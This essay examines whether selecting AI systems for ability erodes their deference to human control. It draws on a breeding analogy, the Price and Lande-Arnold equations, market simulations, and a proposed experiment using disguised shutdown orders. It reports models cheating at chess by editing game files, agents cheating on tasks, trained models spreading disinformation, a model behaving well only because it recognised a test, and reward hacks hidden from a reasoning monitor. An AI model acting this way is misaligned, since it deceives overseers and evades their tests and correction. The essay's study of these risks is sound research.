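A language model playing the same game can do much more. In early 2025, Palisade Research asked several models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games, for example by changing the file that recorded the position, and DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. Both models, now very old, were far weaker players than the engine, but they were harder to control because they could do a wider range of things.

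The chess example supports Boudry's wider claim that a system can become extremely able without becoming ambitious. It also gives developers a good reason to build narrow systems where those are enough. But companies are competing to sell general agents, so the evidence on whether deference lasts has to come from those agents.

Recent evidence about general agents doesn't support a simple rule that abler systems are harder to control. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security startup Gray Swan, which recorded how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several companies that trail these two had rates above 10%. Developers had strong reason to select against cheating after the attack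 on Hugging Face, so the results are roughly what Boudry would expect breeders to achieve. However, cheating is much easier to detect than unwillingness to shut down, which Gray Swan's test didn't measure.

### Correlated traits

Whether selection for ability changes deference depends on whether the two are correlated traits, as Belyaev suspected tameness and floppy ears were in his foxes. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure selection on several traits at once. For deference, the standard equation comes to

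Δd = V·D + C·A

Here Δd is the change in average deference over one generation. D and A are the strengths of direct selection for deference and for ability, meaning how much each trait helps a variant leave copies when the other trait stays the same. V is the amount of inherited variation in deference, and C is the covariance, or how much inherited deference and ability vary together.

Suppose V is 1, C is −0.3, and a market selects for ability at strength 1 but does not select for or against deference. Deference then falls by 0.3 in each generation. Developers can hold it steady by selecting for deference at strength 0.3, but this slows the growth of ability. If ability also has an inherited variation of 1, it grows by 0.91 per generation instead of 1.

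Müller and colleagues in effect predict that C is negative. For Boudry's chess engines, C is zero because no version is more or less willing to accept correction than another. C could also be positive, perhaps because more capable models are better at interpreting what their overseers mean. The equation requires only inherited variation, not genes, so it applies to AI. But nobody seems to have measured C for deference.

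### A market that bred bad arithmetic

In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how strongly one trait can follow another that it is correlated with. They had 20 AI agents in a simulated market answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. In each round, the agents had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with every task.

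Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced them. For each replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only this rewritten prompt.

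At the start, agents lost about the same amount in both markets. Agents in the accuracy market got 37% of answers right, so they lost an average of 215 units a round. Agents in the token market wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost an average of 209 units. At these rates, an average agent in either market would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, in which there was no money, and they removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. The averages were:

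| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market did not directly penalize it. The model multiplies large numbers much more reliably when it writes out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens by removing those steps also reduced accuracy. By the final rounds, prompts in the token market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. It was similar in all three conditions, which suggests that it comes from the model and not from the markets. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

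No agent could have planned any of this. The agents had no feedback, no memory of earlier rounds and no information about how the market paid them. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't have the payment rule either.

The neutral condition removes the selection term of the Price equation, apart from chance, and leaves the transmission term. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, the rise could also be chance. Perhaps half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market therefore came from rewriting. The fall in the token market is better evidence of selection, because it went against the tendency to elaborate. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the longer answers in the accuracy market, which were not clearly longer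 than those in the neutral condition.

The design has several limits. The researchers tested one model on one kind of problem and adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and written working go together, so the experiment can't show how common such links are. They also didn't run a market that priced both traits, which would have shown how large a fine for wrong answers is needed to prevent the collapse.

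Boudry could add that people set the rules in both markets, which makes this breeding, and that real customers would soon drop a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that bad agents are less likely to succeed where customers check the work, but point out that in some fields nobody can or does check it. Willingness to accept shutdown is hard to check. It may also add to an agent's costs, as written working does, because pausing to consult a person uses extra tokens and time. A market that charged for both might breed agents that consult people less, even if every customer wanted to be consulted.

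### Winning audiences and sharing resources

Training can have similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to win over simulated audiences of shoppers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so the figures may not carry over to people, but the direction matches what happened to GPT-4o when OpenAI gave more weight to users' ratings.

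Selection doesn't always make behaviour worse. In Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiment, agents could give some of their resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase. The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the change could have come from how each model writes strategies rather than from selection.

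None of these experiments measures deference directly. They measured arithmetic, honesty and generosity, and no agent in them received an order to stop.

### Whether deference under test predicts deference elsewhere

Developers could avoid the problem of correlated traits by selecting for deference itself, but they would have to judge deference by their systems' behavior. Boudry replies that breeders have always judged by outward traits, though he accepts that doing so with AI carries some risk.

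His reply works as long as the animal behaves in much the same way whether or not the breeder is testing it. Selection can make behavior differ between the two situations, even in very simple creatures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes the case of a researcher who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested mutants in a separate environment and removed the ones that copied too fast. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in the test environment and quickly everywhere else. They were short programs that understood nothing about tests, but selection could produce this behavior as long as they could detect some difference between the two environments.

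A language model can detect many more such differences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Google's Argon model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results. He quotes Argon's reasoning for deciding not to hijack a compiler, which was that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but this reason for it would disappear if no researcher were likely to find out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This result is less reassuring if Argon recognised them as tests.

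Unlike dog breeders, who could never read a dog's thoughts, AI developers can read a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning becomes less useful as evidence once training acts on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

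If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The behavioral selection model would predict this, since an AI that cheats without saying so avoids the penalty. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, to keep the reasoning informative.

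Testing can also make a model look worse than it usually is. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. This version cheated freely on graded tasks, but it refused, as the normal version does, when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or someone urged it to escape onto the internet. It complied only when the researchers told it it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

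The effects of other kinds of training spread much further, as in emergent misalignment. Some of the researchers who discovered that effect also found that a model trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds expressed nineteenth-century views about women. So the C in Lande and Arnold's equation may vary between settings. Ability and deference could be positively correlated in ordinary work and negatively correlated on graded tasks, or the reverse, and a developer who measured them in only one of these settings might get the sign wrong for the other.

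### An experiment that could decide it

Pilgrim and colleagues' market could be the basis of a better test. Researchers would breed agents for ability and measure deference where the agents couldn't tell that anyone was measuring it:

1. Start populations of agents on several models from the same family, from weak to strong.
2. Select some populations for finished work only, some for finished work and obeying orders to stop, and some at random. Let agents inherit small sets of retrained parameters as well as prompts.
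3. In a few jobs, have someone with legitimate authority order the agent to stop. Give the agent a way of ignoring or blocking the order that really works, inside a sealed copy of a company's computer system. In some cases, give it good evidence that the order is a mistake.
4. Issue half of these orders in obvious tests and disguise the rest as part of ordinary work.

The randomly selected populations would give an estimate of C. Müller and colleagues should expect deference to fall in the populations selected only for work, and to fall faster with stronger models. If deference stayed level in those populations, Boudry would be right that ability and control are separate matters. If it fell in them but held where the researchers also rewarded obedience, he would be right about breeders but wrong to rely on chess engines. The worst result would be agents that obeyed in the obvious tests but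 not in the disguised ones, because the researchers would then have bred agents good at recognising tests.

Researchers would also need to check the disguise. They could ask the strongest model to sort the disguised orders from real ones, and trust the results only if it did no better than guessing. They would also need many orders. If agents obey all 3,000 disguised orders, researchers can be about 95% confident that the agents disobey fewer than one in 1,000. For the same confidence about one in a million, they would need 3 million.

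Even then, the results would cover only existing models. If deference held steady across six models of increasing ability, we would have good reason to expect it in the seventh, unless the seventh was the first that could see through the disguise.
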